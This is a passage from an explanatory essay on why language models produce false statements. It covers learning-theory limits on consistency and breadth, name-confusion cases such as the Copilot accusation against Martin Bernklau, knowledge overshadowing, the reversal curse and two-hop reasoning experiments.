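No learner can achieve both consistency and breadth if the list does not allow identification in Gold's sense and an algorithm can decide whether any given string is in the generator's output set. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that every generator that writes one token at a time meets the second condition, so the result covers language models.

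The proof shows that a learner with both properties could be used to build one that identifies the target, K. In the simplest case, the output set and the examples together eventually equal K. The new learner could compare this combined set with each candidate on the first 10 strings, then the first 100, and so on, each time choosing the first candidate that matches. Every wrong candidate before K differs from K on some string, so the choice would eventually settle on K, which the first condition says no learner can do.

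If the smallest example so far in the list of integers is −5, a learner that includes −6 in its output set risks an error, but leaving it out risks missing part of the target. If the only candidates are the multiples of 3 and the even numbers, a learner can identify the target and cover all of it without error.

These definitions consider which strings a model can produce and ignore how often it produces them. A typical language model gives every token some probability, however small, so its output set contains every string unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens. Without such a cutoff, the model has breadth but lacks consistency, even if it writes a false sentence only once in a trillion attempts. Kalai and colleagues' bound for base models does concern how often errors occur.

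Later work removed the condition about deciding membership. Charikar and Pabbaraju constructed a list for which no generator of any kind achieves both properties. A follow-up by Kalavasis and colleagues, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), also drops the condition and characterises the lists that allow breadth.

### How much a valid learner can cover

A learner that can't cover the whole target may still cover a large part of it. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei put the target's strings in a fixed order and measure what fraction of the first n strings the learner ever outputs. The lower density is the lowest value that this fraction keeps coming close to as n grows. For some lists, the original algorithm's output has a lower density of zero.

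Kleinberg and Wei later designed a learner that eventually makes no errors and has a lower density of at least 1/2 for every list. No learner can guarantee more, because learners get no credit for strings the adversary reveals first, and the adversary can always reveal half of them first. This limit results from the scoring, so it applies even if the list has only one candidate. The guarantee falls if the adversary reveals only part of the target. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) gives a limit of α/2 when the revealed part has density α, so a corpus that covers 60% of the target would allow a guarantee of 30%.

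A learner's output can have large gaps even when its average coverage is high. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) gives the example of removing the numbers from 2^k to 2^k + k for every k. This removes 11 numbers starting at 1,024 and 21 starting at 1,048,576. The gaps grow without limit, but the fraction of numbers removed approaches zero. Kleinberg and Wei prove that for some lists, every learner that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of the target almost empty. If nearby strings concern related subjects, such a learner could cover half of all truths but almost none about some subjects.

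A learner can generate more of the target on time if it is allowed occasional errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) counts a string only if the learner outputs it by a deadline, such as step i² for the i-th string in the target. Under this rule, for some lists, a learner that eventually stops making errors has a lower density of zero, whatever the deadlines. A learner whose error rate only shrinks towards zero can reach 1/2 if the deadlines grow faster than linearly in i. With a deadline of i², its error rate after t steps must not shrink faster than 1/√t.

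Negative examples help more. Kalavasis and colleagues show that breadth and consistency are compatible for every list if the learner also sees invalid strings labeled as invalid. Every wrong candidate either lacks a valid string or contains an invalid one, so an example eventually rules it out. In the list of integers, the labeled example "−6 is not in the target" would rule out every candidate that contains −6.

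The same holds for detecting errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting a generator's hallucinations from valid examples alone is as hard as identifying the language, but that labeled negative examples make detection possible for every list. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as support for fine-tuning with human feedback, since people can mark a model's outputs as wrong. However, the theorems assume that the learner eventually sees a label for every string, while real feedback covers only a tiny fraction of what a model could write.

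### A learner that sees only theorems

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and its theorems are the sentences provable from them. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, a list of theorems is an error-free corpus.

An algorithm can list all the theorems of a formal theory and nothing else. It goes through every finite sequence of symbols, checks whether each is a correct proof, and if so prints the sentence proved. Every theorem eventually appears, but the algorithm doesn't decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable. If a sentence has not appeared after a billion steps, there may be no proof, or the proof may be longer than any checked so far. For many theories, including ordinary arithmetic, no algorithm can decide this for every sentence.

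In *Can we apply formal theory analysis to the truth of LLM outputs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sergia imagines a learner that sees the first n sentences from such a list and learns to predict the next symbol. Sergia suspects that no algorithm can even approximate the probability that a true formula starts with a particular symbol. As the machine prints more formulas, the observed frequency might rise and fall without settling. Sergia tentatively concludes that a language model would memorise the true statements in its corpus and fail to generalise to others, but presents this as an intuition and asks specialists to check it.

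One reply is that a program can write only theorems without such probabilities. It can search for a proof first and then write the conclusion one symbol at a time. Every beginning it writes can then be continued into a theorem, and it never has to decide whether other beginnings can be. A language model or a person would need unlimited working space to do this in general.

Generalising from theorems is also easy if the learner has a valid rule. From any theorem A it can infer "A or B", where B is any sentence, so it can produce new theorems forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee holds for any order of examples, whereas the frequencies in Sergia's argument depend on the order in which the machine prints the formulas. But their algorithm can't simply use sets of theorems as its candidates, because checking whether a string belongs to a candidate would then require deciding whether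 it is provable.

Sergia's doubt is stronger for a learner that relies on statistical regularities, which can fail as the earlier rule that odd numbers are prime did. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 times 41.

Language models may be good at finding theorems despite this limit. Human mathematicians also guess from patterns before they look for a proof, and a model's guesses may be as good as theirs or better. But guaranteeing that a guess is true takes a proof or a check. Theorems are also an unusual kind of truth, so limits on predicting them may not apply to statements about history or everyday life.

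Even with a perfect validity check, a learner must choose how broad its output should be. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) give the learner access to a proof checker and distinguish valuable theorems from trivial ones. If the learner outputs everything the checker accepts, it covers every valuable theorem without stating anything false, but it also produces endless trivial ones. For example, Li and colleagues generated a verified equation involving the golden ratio and the gamma and zeta functions that reduces to 1 + 1 = 2.

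They also calculate how avoiding trivial theorems limits coverage of valuable ones in one family of languages. If the mathematical literature records a share α of the valuable theorems, a learner that outputs only finitely many trivial theorems can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones. A learner that never stops producing trivial theorems can cover 1 − α/2, even if their share of its output shrinks toward zero. For α = 0.6, these limits are 30% and 70%. With the checker, errors that would have been false statements are trivial ones instead, but the checker can't identify which theorems are worth proving.

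### How far the model fits real systems

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's guarantee sets no limit on how long the learner may keep making errors, and the learner can't tell when it has stopped making them. Kalavasis and colleagues show that when the examples are random, the probability of an error falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the rate depends on the target and the distribution, so developers can't learn from this result how many examples would be enough.

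Prompts make the problem harder. Suppose two candidates both contain every string that starts with "a". Of the strings that start with "b", the first contains only those of odd length and the second only those of even length. A learner that has seen only examples starting with "a", however many, can't know how to complete a prompt that starts with "b". Without prompts, it could keep to strings that start with "a". A chatbot is in a similar position when a user asks about a subject missing from its training data, except that it can decline to answer.

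Assuming a list of candidates is a strong assumption. Nobody has a list of every way the world might be, and the theorem also requires the list to be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) examines larger collections. For some of these, a learner can succeed only if it is allowed to keep making errors forever at a certain rate. For at least one, an adversary can prevent any given learning algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

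Arbitrary facts can have this effect. Suppose each of infinitely many people has a secret whole number, and every possible assignment of numbers is a candidate, which makes too many candidates to list. The adversary can choose each person's number only when revealing it, and pick one that the learner hasn't guessed for that person. The learner is never right, although all its examples are true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result therefore doesn't conflict with the argument about birthdays, because a countable list of candidates excludes this kind of unlimited arbitrariness. If only finitely many facts are arbitrary, a learner can avoid errors by leaving them out, but its output then has less breadth.

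The impossibility of combining consistency with breadth applies to any program that writes one token at a time, including language models. But the theorem that guarantees valid output is about specially designed learners that discard candidates one by one, and it doesn't show that training a model to predict text has the same effect.

Finally, statements about the world can stop being true, whereas a formal language never changes. "The Empire State Building is the tallest building in the world" was true in 1950 and is false now. If this sentence is among the examples, the algorithm discards every candidate that lacks it, including the one that describes the world today. Adding the date would fix this sentence, because it will always be true that the building was the tallest in 1950. But people often leave out the date, and a learner that sees only the sentence cannot recover it.

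## True sentences about different things with the same name

Leaving the date out of a true sentence can make it false later. A name can cause similar trouble without any time passing, because two people may share it. Philosophers call the resulting mistake equivocation: using one word or name in two senses within an argument, so that true premises seem to support a false conclusion. Suppose that Priya plays cricket:

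All bats are mammals.
Priya's birthday present was a bat.
Therefore, Priya's birthday present was a mammal.

The argument seems to have the same form as the earlier one about Madonna, and both premises are true. But "bat" means a flying animal in the first premise and sports equipment in the second. If we write bat-1 for the animal and bat-2 for the equipment, the premises become "All bat-1s are mammals" and "Priya's birthday present was a bat-2". They no longer share a term, so nothing follows about the present. The mistake is to treat two terms as one. The rule itself is valid, unlike in some other fallacies.

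### Two people called John Smith

Suppose an error-free corpus contains two sentences about two different men, a dentist in Leeds and a builder in Hull:

John Smith is a dentist in Leeds.
John Smith went to prison for fraud in 2019.

Suppose the training text contains two true sentences, "John Smith is a dentist in Leeds" and "John Smith went to prison for fraud in 2019", but the second is about a different John Smith, who is a builder. A model that has learned to associate both descriptions with the name may write "John Smith, a dentist in Leeds, went to prison for fraud in 2019". This is false of both men, because the dentist never went to prison and the builder is not a dentist. Combining two true sentences is normally a safe inference, but it preserves truth only if the name refers to the same man in both.

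The earlier claim that only generalisations from a true corpus can be false holds only if each name refers to the same thing throughout. The sentence about the dentist only looks like a deduction, because the two original sentences are about different people. Each writer knew which John Smith they meant but didn't specify it in the text. Even copying a true sentence exactly can produce a false answer. If a patient asks whether her dentist, John Smith, has a criminal record, the model might repeat the second sentence word for word, although it is about the other John Smith.

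A longer memory prevented the confusion of the capitals, but here even a model that retains both sentences perfectly has no way to distinguish the two men, because neither sentence indicates that there are two. A human fact-checker with only these sentences would have the same difficulty.

### A fiddler and a court reporter

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of an AI Overview, a generated summary that Google can show at the top of its search results. MacIsaac later sued Google, alleging that the summary falsely listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and wrongly placed him on the national sex offender registry (Search Engine Journal, *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*). The First Nation apologised publicly after the cancellation.

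The information was about another person, from Newfoundland, according to Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*. MacIsaac believes the man had the same name as him, according to New Hit Singles' *Canadian musician’s show cancelled after AI wrongly labels him a sex offender*. If so, the case closely resembles the John Smith example. A shared surname might also have been enough, since news reports often use only the surname after the first mention. No court has examined the explanation. MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 for at least $1.5 million, but ended the lawsuit with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July, according to Powless's (2026) *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

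The error could have come from associations the model learned in training or from web pages that Google's system retrieved for the search. A Google spokesperson said in December that when the feature misinterprets web content, the company uses those cases to improve its systems. This suggests that retrieved pages were the source, but she was describing the feature in general, so the source of this error cannot be determined.

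In 2024 the German court reporter Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it would pick up his articles. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, which cites the public broadcaster SWR, Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a mortician who had exploited grieving women. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these descriptions fitted defendants in cases Bernklau had covered.

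Martin Bernklau had reported on crime, but the false output described him as the criminal. Only one person of that name was involved. An article might truthfully describe a defendant's crimes under the byline "Martin Bernklau". A model that has learned that the name and the crimes occur together, but not how they are related, may then name the reporter as the criminal. Giving every person in the corpus a unique number would distinguish two people named John Smith, but it would not have prevented the error about Bernklau. Heise online points out that lawyers and judges could face the same problem.

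Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the error to the statistical workings of the language model. That explanation fits whether Copilot's model was trained on the articles or Copilot retrieved them when Bernklau typed his name, so again the source cannot be determined.

James Keene served 17 months in prison for a marijuana offence, and his time there with a suspected serial killer inspired the television series *Black Bird*, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*. In a US federal lawsuit, Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and later as serving it for the murders of three women. The system may have attributed another man's crimes to him.

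The reference to Wikipedia suggests that the system retrieved a page. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the Wikipedia article did not contain the claim. If so, the system either misread the article or invented the reference. Keene also alleges that Google privately apologised and called the statements an "unknown error". His allegations remain unproven.

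### Frequent facts that displace rarer ones

The surrounding words usually show which bat or which John Smith a text is about. A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and "bat" starts with the same vector in every sentence. Later layers change that vector using information from the other tokens. "Bat" therefore ends up with a different vector in "the batsman dropped his bat" than in "the bat slept in a cave", and the model can continue the two sentences differently.

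A model can't reliably tell apart people or things with the same name if the text contains no clue. A prompt such as "John Smith was born in" doesn't indicate which man is meant, so the model will tend to favour whichever man appears more often in the corpus. The model can also fail when there is a clue but it has too little effect on the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this second failure knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. For example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea may answer "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician, because "North Korea" strongly affects the answer and "singer" has almost no effect.

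Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) by training models from scratch on data in which they controlled how often each fact occurred. They illustrate the design with two phrases, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". Both begin with "Happy", and the next word determines the ending. If "Happy New Year" is much more common, the model may write "Happy Groundhog Year", which combines parts of two correct phrases into an incorrect one.

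The training sequences consisted of tokens drawn from a model's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues could count these sequences exactly, whereas the same fact can appear in ordinary text in too many wordings to count. The ratio of common to rare statements ranged from 2:1 to 100:1, with 100 sets for each ratio. At 5:1, a set contained five statements with the common ending and one with the rare ending. The models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, or numerical weights.

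Zhang and colleagues then calculated a relative hallucination rate, R. This is the probability that the model gives the common ending when the rare one is correct, divided by the probability that it gives the common ending when the common one is correct. If a model writes "Year" after "Happy New" 90% of the time and after "Happy Groundhog" 45% of the time, R is 0.5. A model that completely ignored the distinguishing word would have an R of 1.

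They found that R rose with three quantities, which they varied one at a time:

R(P) = α log(P/P₀)
R(L) = β log(L/L₀)
R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, L is the number of tokens in the prompt divided by the number that distinguish the rare statement, and S is the number of parameters. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens by the paper's count, and only "singer" distinguishes the rare statement, so L is 7. Because the relation is logarithmic, raising P from 2:1 to 10:1 increases R as much as raising it from 10:1 to 50:1. The formulas can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and a model can't give the wrong ending more than 100% of the time.

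Frequency matters because learning a distinction reduces the average loss less when one of the two cases is rare. Suppose a model ignores the distinguishing word and predicts each ending as often as it occurs overall. Its average loss on the ending is about 0.45 when the ratio is 5:1, but only about 0.06 when it is 100:1. Learning the distinction would bring the loss to zero in both cases, so the reduction would be about eight times larger at 5:1 than at 100:1. The probability that the model gives the common ending to a rare prompt is 83% at 5:1 and 99% at 100:1.

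Here the model gave the wrong answer even though the corpus contained the rare statement, whereas in the birthday problem the corpus lacked the fact entirely. Zhang and colleagues think the model generalises the common pattern too far. They support this with a theoretical limit on the model's error on common statements, which falls as those statements become more frequent. But that limit covers only the common statements, so it doesn't prove that the model gets the rare ones wrong.

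The result for model size is surprising, since larger models usually make fewer factual errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and so merge rare statements into common ones. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' larger models followed misleading shallow rules less often. The two experiments tested different things, and Zhang and colleagues' models learned from small sets of artificial sequences, so it would be risky to conclude that a larger chatbot will more often mix up people who share a name.

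Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the formulas could predict errors in existing models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. They used invented facts so that the models could not have learned the answers in earlier training. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the models tended to give Dubai for all six. The predicted error rates differed from the observed rates by an average of 8% in relative terms. For example, a prediction of 46% would be off by 8% if the actual rate were 50%. The pattern therefore also holds for ordinary sentences, though the researchers still controlled the proportions artificially.

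Evidence from ordinary training text is weaker. Zhang and colleagues questioned OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus is public, and counted the relevant mentions in that corpus. When they asked the model to list outstanding male nurses, it included a woman and someone from soccer. The corpus mentioned female nurses about 22 times as often as male ones. This imbalance fits the explanation, but a few hand-picked questions can't show how much of the error it caused.

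They also tried a few larger models. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When the prompt included a longer description of the box's contents, GPT-4o answered 50%, which is the answer to the usual version of the thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. When asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. This mistake comes closest to a confusion of names, although the two papers share only part of a title. These are single answers from 2025, so they show that models of that size could make such mistakes but don't establish how often they did.

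### Amplifying the neglected word

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no further training. It first hides words in the prompt one at a time. If hiding "singer" barely changes the model's predictions, "singer" probably had too little effect. CoDA then gives each plausible token a score:

score = log p(token, given the full prompt) − log p(token, given the prompt without the neglected word)

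For example, suppose adding the word "singer" to the prompt lowers the probability of "Kim" from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises the probability of the first token of a real singer's name from 0.01 to 0.1. Their scores are about −0.18 and 2.30, so CoDA chooses the singer's token. To avoid choosing nonsense, it considers only tokens at least 1% as probable as the most probable one.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each model simply chose the most probable token and when it used CoDA.

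| Test | Llama-2-7b-chat | With CoDA | Mistral-7b | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Documents with a changed name | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Dates of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Artificial token sequences | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

In the first test, the model was told to end "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts" instead of the usual "words". In the second, it read a document in which the name that answered a question had been replaced with another, and it had to give the new name. A correct answer here shows that the model followed the document, even though the answer is false in the real world.

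CoDA improved every result in the table, but the models were still wrong more than half the time on three of the four tests. Asking for a chain of thought helped with the changed names but slightly lowered the scores on dates. With CoDA, Llama-2-7B's scores fell by between one and two percentage points on two general tests, HellaSwag and MMLU, but rose slightly on three others. CoDA worked less well as the imbalance grew.

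CoDA can only amplify a clue that is already in the prompt, such as the word "dentist" in "Where does the dentist John Smith live?" If the user just asks "Where does John Smith live?", a chatbot would have to ask which man the user means or describe both separately.

### Whether a model's words have a meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's words have no meaning. They hold that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. If they are right, a model's "bat" never means the animal or the sports equipment, so its meaning can't shift from one to the other. The model's sentences also can't be false, strictly speaking.

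To defend the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners would naturally take her to mean the equipment, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. She doesn't have to intend this consciously. She has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and it is enough that one of them led her to speak.

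They argue that a model has nothing comparable, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses. The vectors are the same only until later layers take the context into account. But this doesn't answer their other argument, that a set of vectors can be interpreted in endless ways. They argue that nothing in a model that has learned only to predict tokens shows that its vectors represent words, let alone animals.

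Some philosophers reply that the meaning of a model's words comes from outside the model. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. They argue that she can refer to him because she learned the name from people who used it for him, and that a language model may be in the same position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy intends, at least implicitly, to use the name as others do. A general link between a model's words and English speakers' use of them also wouldn't determine which kind of bat, or which John Smith, a particular sentence is about.

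Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name in a model's output refers to the main source of the information associated with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. There may be no main source among them, or it may be a famous boxer. If it is the boxer, a model that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. On this theory, the person mentioned most often could displace the others in what the name refers to, as well as in the model's predictions.

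Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no meaningful mental states, because the outputs depend on a language that already exists.

Researchers can study false outputs without settling this dispute. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers give a model's words a meaning by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers "Yes, a bat", the reader will think of the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation. The sentence about the dentist who went to prison is false in this sense. The equivocation arises because the corpus's writers meant two men, while the reader takes the output to be about one.

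In January 2026, Google argued in Keene's case that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because they come with disclaimers, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). In September, the judge let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that he treated whether a disclaimer had appeared as a disputed fact. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* describes a separate case in which the Regional Court of Munich found that an AI Overview had falsely accused two German publishers of fraud, and that Google could be liable.

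## Facts a model has learned but cannot reverse or combine

The model in the John Smith example wrongly combined two true sentences. Language models can also fail to combine true sentences when they should, or to draw a simple conclusion from a single sentence. A model may therefore be unable to answer a question even when the answer follows from its training text, and if it answers anyway, it may say something false.

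### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A". The researchers invented people and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, so that no model could have seen them in earlier training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact. The name always came before the description for one group of people, and after it for another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest GPT-3 model when the researchers asked about the facts in new words.

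| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because it is harder to reproduce a description exactly than a name.

A model that scores zero might still have partial knowledge, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probability it gave to the correct name. In all four sizes of GPT-3 they tested, the correct name was no more probable after a description than a random name from the training data. Larger datasets didn't help, and neither did adding facts about other people in both orders, which might have taught the model that such sentences can be reversed.

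In a second experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs that GPT-4 had got right and asked it to name each parent's child. It succeeded for only 33% of them, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. If GPT-4 could reverse every fact it had learned, it would have scored close to 100%.

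The evidence from celebrities is weaker than the evidence from invented people, because Berglund and colleagues did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such fine-tuning, were much better at naming the parent than the child too.

As a control, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models a prompt containing the sentence about the invented person, followed by the reverse question. Given three worked examples, models of every size answered all or nearly all of these questions correctly. So the models could reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, although they had not done so with sentences learned in training.

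### When "A is B" can be turned round

The inference from "A is B" to "B is A" is valid when "is" states an identity. If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The description must fit exactly one person, and Berglund and colleagues wrote their descriptions to do so.

Many sentences with "is" or "are" don't state an identity. For example, "All bats are mammals" is true, but "All mammals are bats" is false. A model that learned to reverse every such sentence would produce many false statements from true text, so some bias against reversing is useful.

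The sentences about parents need a slightly different rule, because the relation changes when the names swap places. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) therefore defines the problem using a relation R and its inverse R⁻¹. A model handles "a R b" well but has difficulty with "b R⁻¹ a". The inverse of "is the mother of" is "is a child of", with "a" instead of "the" because a mother may have several children. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 ten times partly because it might correctly name a sibling of the celebrity they had in mind.

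A model that fails to reverse a fact might fail because of the word order, or because it hasn't learned how "father" relates to "son". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) points out that most earlier tests favour the first explanation without ruling out the second. One way to separate them is to train a model on "A is the father of B" and ask "Who is the son of A?" Answering requires the inverse relation, but A still comes before B.

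### Why the training signal runs one way

A base model learns to predict each token from the text before it. If we treat each name and title as a single token, the loss on "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" is the sum of three terms:

−log P(Uriah Hawthorne)
−log P(composed | Uriah Hawthorne)
−log P(Abyssal Melodies | Uriah Hawthorne composed)

Lowering the third term makes the title more probable after the composer's name. The reverse question requires predicting the name after the title, and none of the terms involves that prediction. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes the training signal as directional for this reason.

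A model can give "Abyssal Melodies" a probability of 0.99 after "Uriah Hawthorne composed" and give "Uriah Hawthorne" a probability of 0.001 after "Abyssal Melodies was composed by" without breaking any law of probability. Bayes' rule lets us calculate P(A | B) from P(B | A), but it doesn't connect these two probabilities, because the model assigns probabilities to strings of text and the two sentences are different strings.

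Training could still have helped indirectly if changing what the model stores about Hawthorne also changed what it stores about *Abyssal Melodies*. Berglund and colleagues suggest, as a sketch of an explanation, that this doesn't happen because each adjustment depends on the prediction the model is making now, not on questions it may have to answer later. They also cite a study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training texts affected a model's output. Texts in which A came before B had far more influence on whether the model wrote B after A than texts in which B came first.

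### Remedies and newer models

If the model fails because it never had to predict the name from the title, developers can train it to do that. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" would become "Tom Cruise of mother the is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". With the same computation, these models did far better on reversals than normally trained models. The researchers also explain that even a corpus the size of the internet doesn't remove the problem, because most facts appear rarely and many will therefore appear in only one order.

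Another approach is to have the model reverse sentences from the training documents, which it can do when they are in its prompt, and add the results to the training data. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that this improved fine-tuned models on both reversals and simple syllogisms.

Some researchers change what the model predicts. In masked training, the program hides words anywhere in a sentence and the model fills them in, so it sometimes has to predict the name at the start from the words that follow. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that such training helps only if it explicitly has the model predict the name that the reverse question asks for. Even then, their measurements suggested that the model stored the two directions as separate facts, rather than as the single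 fact a person would learn.

Diffusion language models can fill in text in any order, but they can still have this problem. *DiffER* (2026) reports that one such model did very poorly on direct reversals such as "Whose parent is B?" Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, say their model design is the first to overcome the reversal curse without specially prepared data or masking. The design builds on an architecture that learns by predicting internal representations.

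The effect is smaller in more recent commercial models but has not gone away. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5's recall rate was 82.9% for questions in the direct order and 74% for reversed ones. Every tested model except Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower recall rate for reversed questions. This disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better on the reversed questions and four did about equally well on both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that models have the association in both directions but can't always recall it.

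That conclusion may be too generous. A multiple-choice question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son contains the name Tom Cruise, so the model can pick the right option by recalling who Tom Cruise's mother is, which is the direction it already knows. The result is also compatible with what Berglund and colleagues found for invented people, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. They controlled the training data so that each of those facts appeared in only one order, whereas GPT-5's training data probably contains many facts in both orders.

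A model can use the same method without being given the options, by listing candidates and checking each one. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes training models to do this in their chain of thought. The training helped somewhat with reversals, but models still did better when they had the original text in the prompt. To find an obscure woman's son this way, a model must first generate his name as a candidate, and the question gives no clue to it.

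### Questions that need two facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether models can combine two facts that they learned separately. They made up 693 sets of facts about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires both facts. For 450 of the sets, the training data included this kind of two-step question with its answer, so that the model could learn to combine facts. They tested the model on the other 243 sets, for which the training data included only the two separate facts.

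Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts, and they did well on the two-step questions if they could write a chain of thought, such as "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the loss, it was about the same for the correct city as for a city taken from another question.

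Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they had stored the facts in the wrong order. A model processes text in a series of layers, so it has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up her birthplace. The researchers trained the marriages into the first half of the layers they used and the birthplaces into the second half, but the models still couldn't combine them. If the facts had originally been spread evenly over the layers, the wrong order would also have caused failures only about half the time, not every time.

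Models did combine facts without a chain of thought in three situations:

- Both facts were in the same training document.
- Both facts were in the prompt, even when it also contained facts about ten other couples.
- The model had learned one of the facts in its original training, and only the other was made up.

In the first situation, if Russ, Hay and Showing all appear in one document in that order, the model can learn to predict Showing directly from Russ, so it may not be combining anything.

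The third situation gives better evidence of whether a model can combine facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 datasets of this kind, the model knew over 99% of the made-up facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. If knowing one fact were independent of knowing the other, a model that always combined the facts it knew would have scored about 64%. Most of the wrong answers therefore came from failing to combine known facts.

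Balesni and colleagues don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. They attribute the general failure to the model having to use "Hay" in two different ways. In learning about Russ's marriage, the model has to produce "Hay" at the end, whereas in learning where Hay was born, it has already read the name. The internal representation that is good for producing the name may be no use for looking up facts about Hay. This also explains why a chain of thought helps, since the model can read "Hay" like any other text once it has written it.

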